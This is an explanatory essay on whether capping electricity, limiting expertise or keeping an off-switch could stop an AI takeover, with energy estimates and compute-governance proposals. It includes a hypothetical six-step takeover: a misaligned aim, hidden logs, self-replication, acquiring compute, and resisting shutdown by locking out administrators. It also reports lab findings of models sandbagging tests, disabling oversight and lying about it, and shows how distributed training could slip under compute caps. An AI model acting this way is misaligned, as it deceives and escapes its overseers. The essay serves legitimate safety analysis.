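# Would limiting an AI system's power supply or field of expertise make an AI takeover manageable?

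## What is the proposal, and what would it have to prevent?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that people can no longer reverse. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and some think it implausible. A common reply to the worry is that machines need electricity and that people can limit or unplug them. This reply has three versions. A power cap is a ceiling on the electricity that an AI system or data centre may draw, set low enough that no dangerous system could run under it. A narrow system is competent in only one field, so a program for designing proteins has no skill in banking or in persuading people. An off-switch is any means people have of stopping a running AI system, from a software command to cutting the electricity. All three are forms of capability control, which limits what an AI system can do without constraining its goals.

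### Turing's remark and Wiener's objection

The idea of controlling thinking machines by switching them off dates back to at least 1951. On 15 May that year, the mathematician Alan Turing gave a BBC radio talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?", which Jones (2004) summarises from the surviving transcript in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Turing held that a digital computer with a suitable program could behave like a brain. He granted that a machine does only what its programmers order, but added that the programmers may not know the consequences of their orders. He also considered where people would stand if machines came to think better than they do, and mentioned that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

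Readers differ on how seriously Turing meant this. The essay *Mocking AI Panic* treats the remark as a joke with some common sense in it, and sets it beside Turing's dry comparison with the danger that the pig or the rat might supersede us. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), writes that Turing put little faith in the idea. The wording favours Russell, because Turing mentioned the switch only as a concession on the way to another point. He said that *even if* people could keep the machines down in this way, they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species.

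In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that people might fail to use an off-switch in time, even if the switch itself works. They must first recognize that the machine has reached the danger point, and having built it does not guarantee that they will. They may also react too slowly, just as a driver can see a wall and still hit it.

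### How people make and run an AI model

The effect of limiting an AI system's electricity or expertise depends on how the technology works, and neither Turing nor Wiener had today's technology in mind. The leading systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

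Training produces a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, which is called inference. Inference happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training did. The gap has narrowed somewhat because newer "reasoning" systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation. The word "compute" covers both the amount of computation and the hardware that supplies it.

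A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a browser, a memory or a command line, and to code that lets it pursue a task over many steps. A chatbot that recommends renting a server relies on a person to act on the recommendation, whereas an agent can rent the server itself.

Cutting the electricity stops inference but leaves the weights on the disk, so the model can be run again once power returns. A power cap on training is also a very different measure from one on inference, because training and inference use such different amounts of power.

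### The argument in three premises

In its strongest form the proposal runs as follows.

1. An AI system can be dangerous on the scale of a takeover only if it draws a great deal of electricity or is competent across many fields.
2. People control both. They own the power stations and the data centres, and they choose what a system learns and which tools it has.
3. People would notice a dangerous system and would act before it was too late.

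If all three hold, people can stop any AI system that moves towards a takeover before it is too late. AI systems could still behave badly and cause disasters, but no takeover would become permanent. This conclusion holds whatever the system aims at, which is much of its appeal, since developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviour their training will produce.

Each premise has some support. Every processor stops when its power is cut. Ross Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists what an AI system out of control would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and the generation and distribution of power. He says it would need all five to function globally, though some of them alone could sustain it locally. The first premise requires only that superhuman skill in one field can be harmless. A calculator is an example, since it is better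 at arithmetic than any person and threatens nobody. It does not prove that no AI system could be dangerous, and Russell counts that argument among those that hardly merit refutation. The third premise has precedents in other industries. Gruetzemacher cites two of them as models: the automatic trading halts of stock exchanges and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors.

The "or" in the first premise needs some care, because one limit is enough only if a dangerous system must have both ample electricity and broad competence. In that case, people can impose whichever limit is easier. If either one is enough to make a system dangerous, they must impose both limits, because a power cap would still allow a general system that uses little electricity, and a limit on expertise would still allow a narrow system to use a whole data centre. Anyone who proposes a single limit is assuming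 that a dangerous system needs both, which is the bolder claim.

### What "manageable" means

A completed takeover is unmanageable by definition, so the claim must be about the events leading up to one. The useful concept is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies to scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible".

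Gruetzemacher's scheme for emergencies distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. In the extremely costly cases, people can still contain the system by denying it the infrastructure it runs on, then remove it before restoring that infrastructure. In the impossible cases, no response will help, so people can only prevent the situation beforehand. He treats the extremely costly cases as manageable, which stretches the word, because his most severe class of response includes shutting down power and production and accepts catastrophic collateral damage. He warns that the loss of power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

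People who propose pulling the plug usually have in mind a step that would cause little disruption. A fair test of the proposal is therefore whether people could regain control before the takeover became irreversible, and with no more disruption than they would actually accept.

This test fits badly when people cede control passively, for instance as AI systems gradually gain economic and governmental influence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts such cases as loss of control, along with scenarios in which AI systems undermine the measures against them. When control is ceded passively, there may be no attack to repel, and even if the off-switch works, nobody may be willing to use it.

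### A takeover in six steps

The active kind of takeover is easier to describe, and it shows where each limit should take effect. Suppose a company trains a general system to look after its computers and deploys it as an agent with access to its servers and accounts. This scenario is hypothetical, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory results that match several of its steps.

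The first step is a misaligned aim, meaning a tendency to act against what the developers intended. The company cannot easily measure whether its computers work well, so the training rewards a low number of reported faults, and the system learns to keep reports low by any means that works. A misaligned aim can also arise when the measure is sound. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead. None of the three limits prevents a misaligned aim. The coin-collecting agent was very narrow and still had the wrong aim, but it was harmless because it could do little to pursue that aim.

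Next, the system conceals what it is doing by editing its logs and making its test results look normal. Researchers have seen simple forms of this. Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would trigger restrictions, and models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. If concealment works, it defeats the third premise of the argument. Narrow expertise is the limit that should prevent it, since a system with no understanding of what people believe, or of how they test it, could hardly mislead them.

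At the third step, the system gains access to other machines by finding a password or a software flaw. It then sets up copies of its own weights on servers the company does not own, which engineers call self-replication. Limiting the system to one field should prevent this too, unless that field is computing. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. The report drew on evidence published before December 2025, so that finding describes the models of that time, not those of late 2026.

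Then the copies acquire more money, accounts and, above all, compute. The power cap targets this step. Running more copies and training a more capable successor both take more electricity, so a ceiling on each data centre's power use would either limit the growth or make it visible. A cap on training could also act before any of these steps, by keeping the most capable models from being built.

The fifth step is resistance to correction. The company finally notices a problem and tries to retrain the system or stop it. Copies elsewhere restore what the company deletes, the system locks administrators out, or it persuades some of the staff that a shutdown would be a mistake. An ordinary off-switch would be enough for a corrigible system, meaning one that does not resist correction. Here the off-switch has to work despite the system's resistance, and this is the last step at which it can work.

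At the sixth step, the AI's position can't be reversed, and no limit helps from then on. There are too many copies to find, or power grids and payment systems depend on them so heavily that removing them would do more harm than people could bear.

People need to break the chain only once, which favours the proposal. To complete it, a system would have to combine several advanced abilities over a long period in the real world, and according to the report, this was beyond the systems it examined. But the steps are not independent. A system that succeeds at concealment makes every later step harder to detect, and people who notice nothing wrong have no reason to switch it off.

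### Bostrom's four kinds of capability control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classification of such measures in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He separated capability control from motivation selection, which shapes a system's aims, and divided capability control into four kinds. Boxing confines a system so that it can affect the world only through a few approved channels, such as a text screen on a computer with no network connection. Incentive methods place the system in surroundings where cooperation serves its own aims, for example because people can withhold a reward. Stunting restricts the system's abilities directly, through slower hardware, less memory or less information. Tripwires are tests that shut the system down if they detect signs of danger.

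A power cap is a form of stunting that limits the system's hardware. Keeping a system to one field is stunting that limits what it learns, and it becomes partly boxing when the developers also withhold tools and network access. The off-switch corresponds to the second half of a tripwire, because it shuts the system down but relies on people to notice when that is needed. Wiener had pointed to this gap. None of the three limits corresponds to incentives.

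Bostrom saw capability control as only a supplement to motivation selection. It works only while the system can't evade it, and the capabilities that make a system worth building also make it better at evading control. Stunting the system further would make it easier to control again, but less useful. Capability control can therefore give people more time, and it may be valuable during development, but unless they intend to confine every very capable system forever, they will eventually have to depend on the system's aims.

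Russell makes the same point more bluntly, arguing that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, will already have thought of the switch and taken steps against it. People can no more "just switch it off", he says, than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, by putting stones on the right squares. This argument is persuasive for a superintelligence but much less conclusive for systems that match people in some respects and fall short in others. It also assumes that foresight can overcome a physical dependence, which Gruetzemacher disputes. He argues that people need not outsmart such a system if they build their defences on physical and mathematical constraints that no intelligence can evade, such as hardware that acts only on cryptographically authorised commands, and rapid shutdown of energy infrastructure by physical means that people control. Whether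 electricity can serve as such a constraint depends first on how much of it a dangerous system would need.

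## How much electricity does a dangerous AI system need?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that a superintelligence would need more electricity than people can generate. If they are right, nobody would have to impose a power cap. Their paper is useful because it expresses a common intuition, that thinking machines use too much power to be a threat, as an equation whose terms anyone can check.

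A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, about what 830 American homes draw on average, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts.

### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan multiply four quantities:

power needed = power of one brain × inefficiency of computers × number of brains to match × margin of superiority

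They assume that the brain uses 12 watts, though 20 is the more usual figure. They estimate the inefficiency of computers from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about ten thousand times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 GW. The simulation also needed more than eight hours to compute one second of brain activity, so they multiply by a further 30,000. They conclude that computers are 27 trillion times less efficient than brains. They then assume that a superintelligence would need three times the combined intellect of 8 billion people, choosing that factor because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

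The product is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or roughly 2% of the sun's total output. If the system has to outdo only one person, the figure is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is still about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022.

The paper gives 900 million as the result of dividing 2.7 GW by 12 watts, but the correct figure is about 225 million. Correcting this makes both totals four times smaller, which hardly matters for numbers this large.

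Stiefel and Coggan's estimate depends on how they count the brain's computation. They assume that equal intelligence requires equal computation, and they measure the brain's computation by how much it would take to simulate its biology. By the same method, a pocket calculator would count as a powerful computer, because simulating the electrons in its circuits takes far more computation than adding two numbers. They acknowledge that imitating the brain without the biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but say this would only reduce the problem. In their own single-brain case, however, it reduces the total to about 970 GW, which is below the 1,200 GW they give for American capacity. Their claim of impossibility then depends on requiring the AI to outthink all of humanity at once. It's not clear why a takeover would require that, given that small groups of people have seized whole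 countries.

Other estimates of the brain's computation are far lower. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Stiefel and Coggan's figures imply a number some 400 million times higher. Nobody knows the true value, but we can avoid the question by comparing how much energy people and machines use to do the same work.

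According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's model GPT-5 typically writes 100,000 to 1 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) to complete a software task that takes a person an hour. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates that writing a million tokens takes between 540 and 1,950 watt-hours, depending on how much text the model has to take into account. The task would therefore take 54 to 1,950 watt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour, so the model needs about 3 to 100 times as much energy as the brain. This comparison is crude because it leaves out the energy for reading input, uses Couch's figures for an older model, and covers only tasks that the model can do. Even so, it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds of billions to agree with Stiefel and Coggan.

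They could answer that fixing software isn't general intelligence, and their definition of superintelligence does exclude success in limited domains. That is a fair defence of their claim about superintelligence. It is a weaker defence of the claim that an AI system can't be dangerous without enormous amounts of electricity, because a system can be dangerous without matching people at everything.

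The human brain is also evidence of how little power intelligence can need. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a whole human being runs on about 100 watts, so nothing in principle prevents general intelligence from running on the power of a large light bulb. Stiefel and Coggan agree about the principle. Their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, claimed that energy use "will prevent" a superintelligence, but the published version says only that one is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current computer architectures. The brain's example means that any limit that energy use places on AI is a limit of present technology, but it doesn't show how soon engineers will approach the brain's efficiency, or whether silicon chips can do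 so at all.

### Power to train, to serve and to run one agent

Much of the confusion about AI and electricity comes from mixing up three quantities that differ by factors of up to a million.

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes more power than any other single AI task. In Epoch AI's database of training runs, OpenAI's GPT-3 drew 4.8 MW in 2020, GPT-4 drew 19 MW in 2023, and xAI's Grok 3 drew 110 MW in 2025. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, the record in that database was still just over 100 MW in August 2026. This may reflect how little developers now publish about their newest models, since data centres have kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power record for a single data centre has been doubling every ten months. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the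 largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

The final training run also accounts for only part of the energy used to make a model. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the last stage of training for Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, and that AI companies use many times more computation on experiments and abandoned models than on final runs.

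Serving a finished model to millions of people takes a comparable amount of power, but the work divides into small independent pieces. A typical chatbot question uses about 0.31 watt-hours, according to *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study in the journal *Joule*. At that rate, the 4 billion or so messages that ChatGPT handled each day in late 2025 would draw only about 52 MW, half of what Grok 3 drew in training. Real services use more because they also run agents and longer chains of reasoning. Couch extrapolated from his own spending to estimate that all of Anthropic's inference drew about 85 MW in early 2026, which he thought was possibly low. In late 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, for inference. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI finds that chips account for about 40% of an AI data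 centre's power. That works out to roughly 1.75 kilowatts per chip in all, or around 840 MW for OpenAI's inference.

Running one agent takes far less than either, but much more than a chat. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged eight weeks of his own work with a coding agent. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed about 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were earlier context that the agent re-read at each step, and 0.4% were text that it wrote. His best estimate is 150 watt-hours per prompt and 3.0 kilowatt-hours per day, with a daily range of 1.2 to 5.9. Couch's lighter use came to 41 watt-hours per session and 1.3 kilowatt-hours per day. *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites an International Energy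 Agency estimate of about 50 watt-hours for one agentic request with reasoning.

Hausfather's agents used an average of 125 watts over 24 hours, about a millionth of the power it took to train Grok 3.

### How many agents can run on a megawatt?

The number of agents that can run under a power cap follows from a simple division:

agents = power cap ÷ (server power, with cooling ÷ agents served at once)

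A server can handle many agents at once because it processes their requests in batches. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts, including cooling, and serves 100 agents. Each agent then accounts for 100 watts, and a cap of 1 megawatt would allow 10,000 of them.

Both inputs are assumptions, and the second is very uncertain. One alternative is to work from the logs. Couch runs two or three agents at a time for a few hours a day. If "a few" means three to six, his 1,300 watt-hours come to 70 to 220 watts per running agent. Another alternative is to start from the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's inference chips could do the daily work of about 7 million people, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, on tasks that current models can perform. At 840 MW, that is 120 watts per worker. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, makes a more modest estimate by assuming that half an hour on one H100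 replaces an hour of expert labour. Epoch AI also divides the available computation by that of a human brain, which gives only about 100,000 workers for the same chips.

| Basis | Watts for each | Number on 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed server: 10 kW, 100 agents | 100 | 10,000 |
| Couch: agents running at once | 70–220 | 4,600–14,000 |
| The Climate Brink: one heavy user's agents, day-and-night average | 125 (50–245) | 8,000 (4,100–20,000) |
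| Epoch AI: human workdays matched | 120 (3–2,100) | 8,300 (480–360,000) |
| Milkweed: human workdays matched | 290 | 3,400 |
| Epoch AI: computation of a human brain | 8,400 | 120 |

Most of the central values lie within a factor of three of the assumed one. I would not read too much into this agreement, because the measurements are not independent. Couch derived his energy figures from Epoch AI's work, and Hausfather used Couch's figures for one of his three methods. The rows also count slightly different things. The full range, from about a hundred to several hundred thousand per megawatt, is a better guide to what is known.

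A more capable system might also need a larger model and longer reasoning. If each agent used a hundred times as much power as today's agents do, a megawatt would still run about a hundred of them.

The formula doesn't hold for very small numbers of agents, because the model's weights have to fit in the chips' memory. A large model typically needs at least one server, even to run a single agent. With eight H100s, that takes about 14 kilowatts, as much as a dozen American homes use on average. A power cap would have to be lower than this to keep even one copy from running, and it would also shut down nearly all other serious computing.

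### Why a fixed cap loosens

The same cap on electrical power allows an AI system to do more each year, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Suppose that each year chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per unit of energy, and better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of three. The same power then achieves 4.2 times as much after one year and about 74 times as much (4.2³) after three.

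The figure for chips is well supported. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, and that of a broader set of chips by 26%. For algorithms, it is important to distinguish training efficiency, which determines what a developer can create under a power cap, from inference efficiency, which determines how many copies of a system with a given ability can run.

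For training, Yudkowsky and Soares cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year and close to the assumed three. If chips follow the slower trend, the same power would do about 45 times as much after three years, instead of 74.

Estimates for inference are higher and much more scattered. Nearly all of them track prices:

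- *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5 to 10 times a year.
- Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a fall of about 13 times a year since 2023, in a study from September 2026.
- An earlier analysis by Epoch AI has 9 to 900 times a year depending on the task, and 40 times for matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions.
- *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies 64 times a year.

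These figures already include better hardware, so multiplying them by 1.4 would count hardware gains twice. They also reflect competition, because a seller who accepts a smaller profit lowers the price without saving electricity. Google's report that the energy used for a median prompt fell 33-fold in one year is more relevant because it measures energy directly, but I wouldn't expect such a large fall every year. If I had to choose a rate for a cap on inference, I would use the low end of the price studies. Even a fivefold improvement each year would compound to 125-fold after three years.

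These gains, however, are for a fixed level of ability, and people have used them to do harder work. Hausfather's median session used about fifteen times as much energy as Couch's, mostly because his agents did more. The power a state-of-the-art agent draws may therefore stay the same or rise, while the power needed for last year's abilities falls sharply.

A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. If a 100 MW limit on training is safe today, then at the example's rates it would have to drop to about 1.4 MW after three years to hold capability at the same level, and to about 18 kW after six, which is enough for one or two servers. This calculation probably overstates the problem somewhat, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and a cap that covered experiments would slow that progress. How much it would slow is unknown, and researchers could still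 think of improvements without large machines.

### How far efficiency can go

Efficiency can't improve forever, so the amount of computing possible under a fixed power cap must eventually stop growing. The best-understood limit, derived by the physicist Rolf Landauer, is that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (a joule is one watt for one second).

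Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this into a limit on AI chips. An operation on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it discards at least 8 bits. Forethought assumes 10, to allow for some intermediate steps. A joule could then power at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Current chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, so they could become about three million times more efficient before reaching this limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory exceed it.

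Present chip technology will stop becoming more efficient well before that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimate that its energy efficiency can still improve by 50 to 1,000 times. At 40% a year, that would take 12 to 21 years, so nobody can count on this limit to keep a power cap effective during the next decade.

Estimates of how much more efficient chips could become depend heavily on what is counted. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study that puts the energy use of today's chips at about 50 quintillion times the physical minimum for producing a token. That minimum covers only the 12 bits of the token itself, but a model performs hundreds of billions of operations to choose it, so Forethought's estimate per operation is more realistic. A commenter in the forum discussion *The next AI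 winter will be due to energy costs* supposes that each operation might erase a million bits, which would leave room for perhaps a thousandfold improvement. Another participant considers a million too high.

Software may have more room to improve in efficiency than chips. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ operations, and supposes that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient as a learner than a person. Forethought then adds a further factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible learning method. The midpoint of the resulting range is a total efficiency gain of about 10¹² times. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and I would treat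 this number as little more than a reason to think that large gains are possible. For comparison, a 20-watt human brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years, or what an average American household uses in six months.

At Forethought's limit for chips, 1 MW would supply the computation of about 30 billion brains if each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Stiefel and Coggan's numbers imply a far higher figure per brain, but 1 MW would still supply nearly 70 brains. The obstacle they describe therefore comes from existing chips rather than the thermodynamics of computation.

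Physical limits can still be useful for safety. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the research organisation RAND share Gruetzemacher's hope of building defences on such limits. These defences would make an attacker use more time, computation or energy and raise the chance of detection, though Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't claim they would be perfect. This seems right to me, and it helps to explain why limiting electricity isn't enough on its own. A system can't compute without energy, but the amount it needs is small and shrinking.

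### What a cap would restrict

A power cap could have its greatest effect on new frontier training. Today's largest runs draw around a hundred megawatts or more for months, and developers plan much larger ones, so a low cap would rule out such runs. It would also limit the experiments that lead up to them. This could delay some dangerous systems by years if governments can enforce the cap and developers can't escape it by spreading a run over many sites. The cap would do nothing about models that developers have already trained.

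A power cap limits the total work that trained models can do each day. An operator can use the same amount of power to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones, but the fast ones usually do less work in total because they use the chips less efficiently.

That ceiling matters because much of the work of a takeover could be divided among many agents. A thousand agents can search a thousand networks for flaws, or hold a thousand conversations, in the time one agent takes for one. If they share what they learn, each also benefits from the experience of all the others. Numbers would matter most in AI research. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier AI companies on the order of 10,000, and its estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI alone is hundreds of times that. If such a workforce could do AI research, it might produce better systems much faster than people do, and those systems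 could speed up the research again. Cutting the workforce's power by 99% would leave 70,000 workers, who might take years to do what the full number could do in months, giving people more time to notice and respond.

But 70,000 is still a lot, and a single megawatt would run about 10,000 agents, roughly as many as the frontier companies have employees. Some steps towards a takeover might also need very few copies. A single agent could steal a password or deceive an administrator, and extra copies would mainly allow more attempts. A cap high enough for ordinary services would leave room for all of this, because the megawatt that runs those agents could instead answer about 77 million chat messages a day, and both uses would give the same reading on an electricity meter.

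## Could governments hold AI to a limit on power or computing?

A power cap would restrict frontier training most, and that is also the easiest AI work to find. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, substations, transformers and usually a grid connection. A developer can't move the data centre abroad as it could its staff or a copy of a model's weights.

Governments and utilities already decide who may connect to the power grid and on what terms. Singapore allocates new data-centre capacity through a government call for applications, and Ireland requires new data centres to provide their own generating capacity. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment. It can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. None of these rules concerns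 AI safety, but a safety rule could take the same form. Before connecting a large site, the utility would wait for a safety authority to confirm who the main customers are and whether the site will train or run frontier models. Utilities already wait for building inspectors in a similar way, and they would not be expected to judge models themselves.

This kind of control can help with dangers that depend on large, identifiable sites. It could slow a race between developers by requiring safety checks before each expansion. It could also make an active takeover harder, because a system that depends on a particular data centre would need to secure the site's electricity, fuel, cooling and staff as well as its software. It has a less direct effect when people cede control gradually, though decisions about new power connections give the public a chance to object. Controlling electricity would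 do little to stop a model that runs on one server, or somebody who uses a chatbot to plan blackmail.

### What to measure

Connection capacity is the simplest thing to limit, since utilities already meter it. But a meter can't distinguish training a model from running a chatbot, and a fixed number of megawatts allows more computing each year. Regulators could instead count chips and weight them by speed, which would account for better chips but not better algorithms. Of these measures, training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is the most closely related to a model's capability. But nobody can measure it from outside the data center, so inspectors would need access to the chips, code and records.

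Existing laws use training compute only to decide which developers have extra duties. As Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who exceed 10²⁶. Neither law forbids larger runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft an actual limit.

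### MIRI's draft agreement

A much more detailed draft comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits on training:

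- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check the code.
- Runs below 10²² need no approval.
- Further training of models that already exist may not exceed 10²³.

The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

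Developers could ignore these limits if they could hide their chips, so the agreement requires any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a secret cluster within the size limit would take a long time to reach the forbidden level.

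Verification would work as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country locates its clusters and submits a register of their chips, which it updates at least every 90 days.
2. Inspectors at the declared sites check what the chips are doing. They can use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared computations to see whether the results match. If they can't verify how chips are being used, the chips must stay off.
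3. Monitors track new chips from the factory to a declared site.
4. If there is credible evidence of a secret site, the coalition can call a challenge inspection, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours.

The last step has a serious weakness because a challenge inspection needs consensus on the coalition's executive council. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. If one did, the agreement would depend on foreign intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom member countries would offer asylum.

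In this scheme, electricity use is only one of several clues to where the chips are. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At the 1.75 kilowatts per chip used earlier, sites of those four sizes would draw 175 megawatts, 17.5 megawatts, 1.75 megawatts and 175 kilowatts. A cluster of 16 would draw only about 28 kilowatts, so a power cap alone could not enforce the agreement's limit.

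The agreement also restricts research on better training algorithms and more efficient chips, because either would make a fixed limit on computing less effective. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. The proposal therefore limits what scientists may study as well as the machines, which is a serious drawback.

It also leaves people free to run existing models. That was easier to defend in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that those models could not do much to advance AI research. They acknowledge that once a model can, governments will have to control inference as well, which is harder to verify and more intrusive. If governments waited until then to adopt a limit, it would therefore have to be stricter.

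### On-site power

A developer who can't get a grid connection can install gas turbines and batteries or build beside a power station. When Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, it exempted sites that power themselves. That exemption makes sense because the pause was about the grid, but in a safety cap it would let developers avoid the limit by generating their own power.

Governments could respond by capping a site's total power consumption, whatever the source, and licensing private generation and backup power. This is convincing for frontier training at a single site, because satellites can see a facility that large even if it isn't connected to the grid, but much less convincing if the developer can split the work among small sites.

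### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates over very fast links, so developers put them in one building. DiLoCo, a family of newer methods, needs fewer exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them, and continue from the result. A 100-megabit-per-second connection, which many homes have, can be enough. These methods waste computation because the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what they learned.

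The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half of MIRI's ceiling. It matched the quality of Meta's older Llama-2-70B, and its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing rather than waiting for data. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, used a simulator to estimate what a determined evader could do beyond that scale. The simulated runs used at most 16 H100s' worth of computing speed at each site and lasted up to about two years. The last column shows how much computation a well-planned run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model.

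| Training operations | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's ceiling) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (California threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Splitting a run of 10²⁵ operations across sites costs about three times as much as using one site. That would deter a company with a legal alternative, but probably not a government that badly wanted the model. The largest run in the table would use about 75,000 chips drawing about 130 megawatts in total, but no single site would draw more than about 28 kilowatts.

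Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as today's frontier systems. The table supports this less strongly than the claim that evaders could cross the legal thresholds. Small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the evader has to train a smaller one for far longer than is efficient. The 10²⁶ run is equivalent to about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations at one site, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and a third of the estimate for GPT-5. Rahman considers this penalty too harsh for moderate overtraining, which developers often choose because smaller models are cheaper to run, but here the overtraining is 51-fold. The simulator also relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, while the largest run would need more than 2,000. It is therefore still speculative that thousands of sites could match the frontier, although two sites could quite believably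 exceed 10²⁴ operations.

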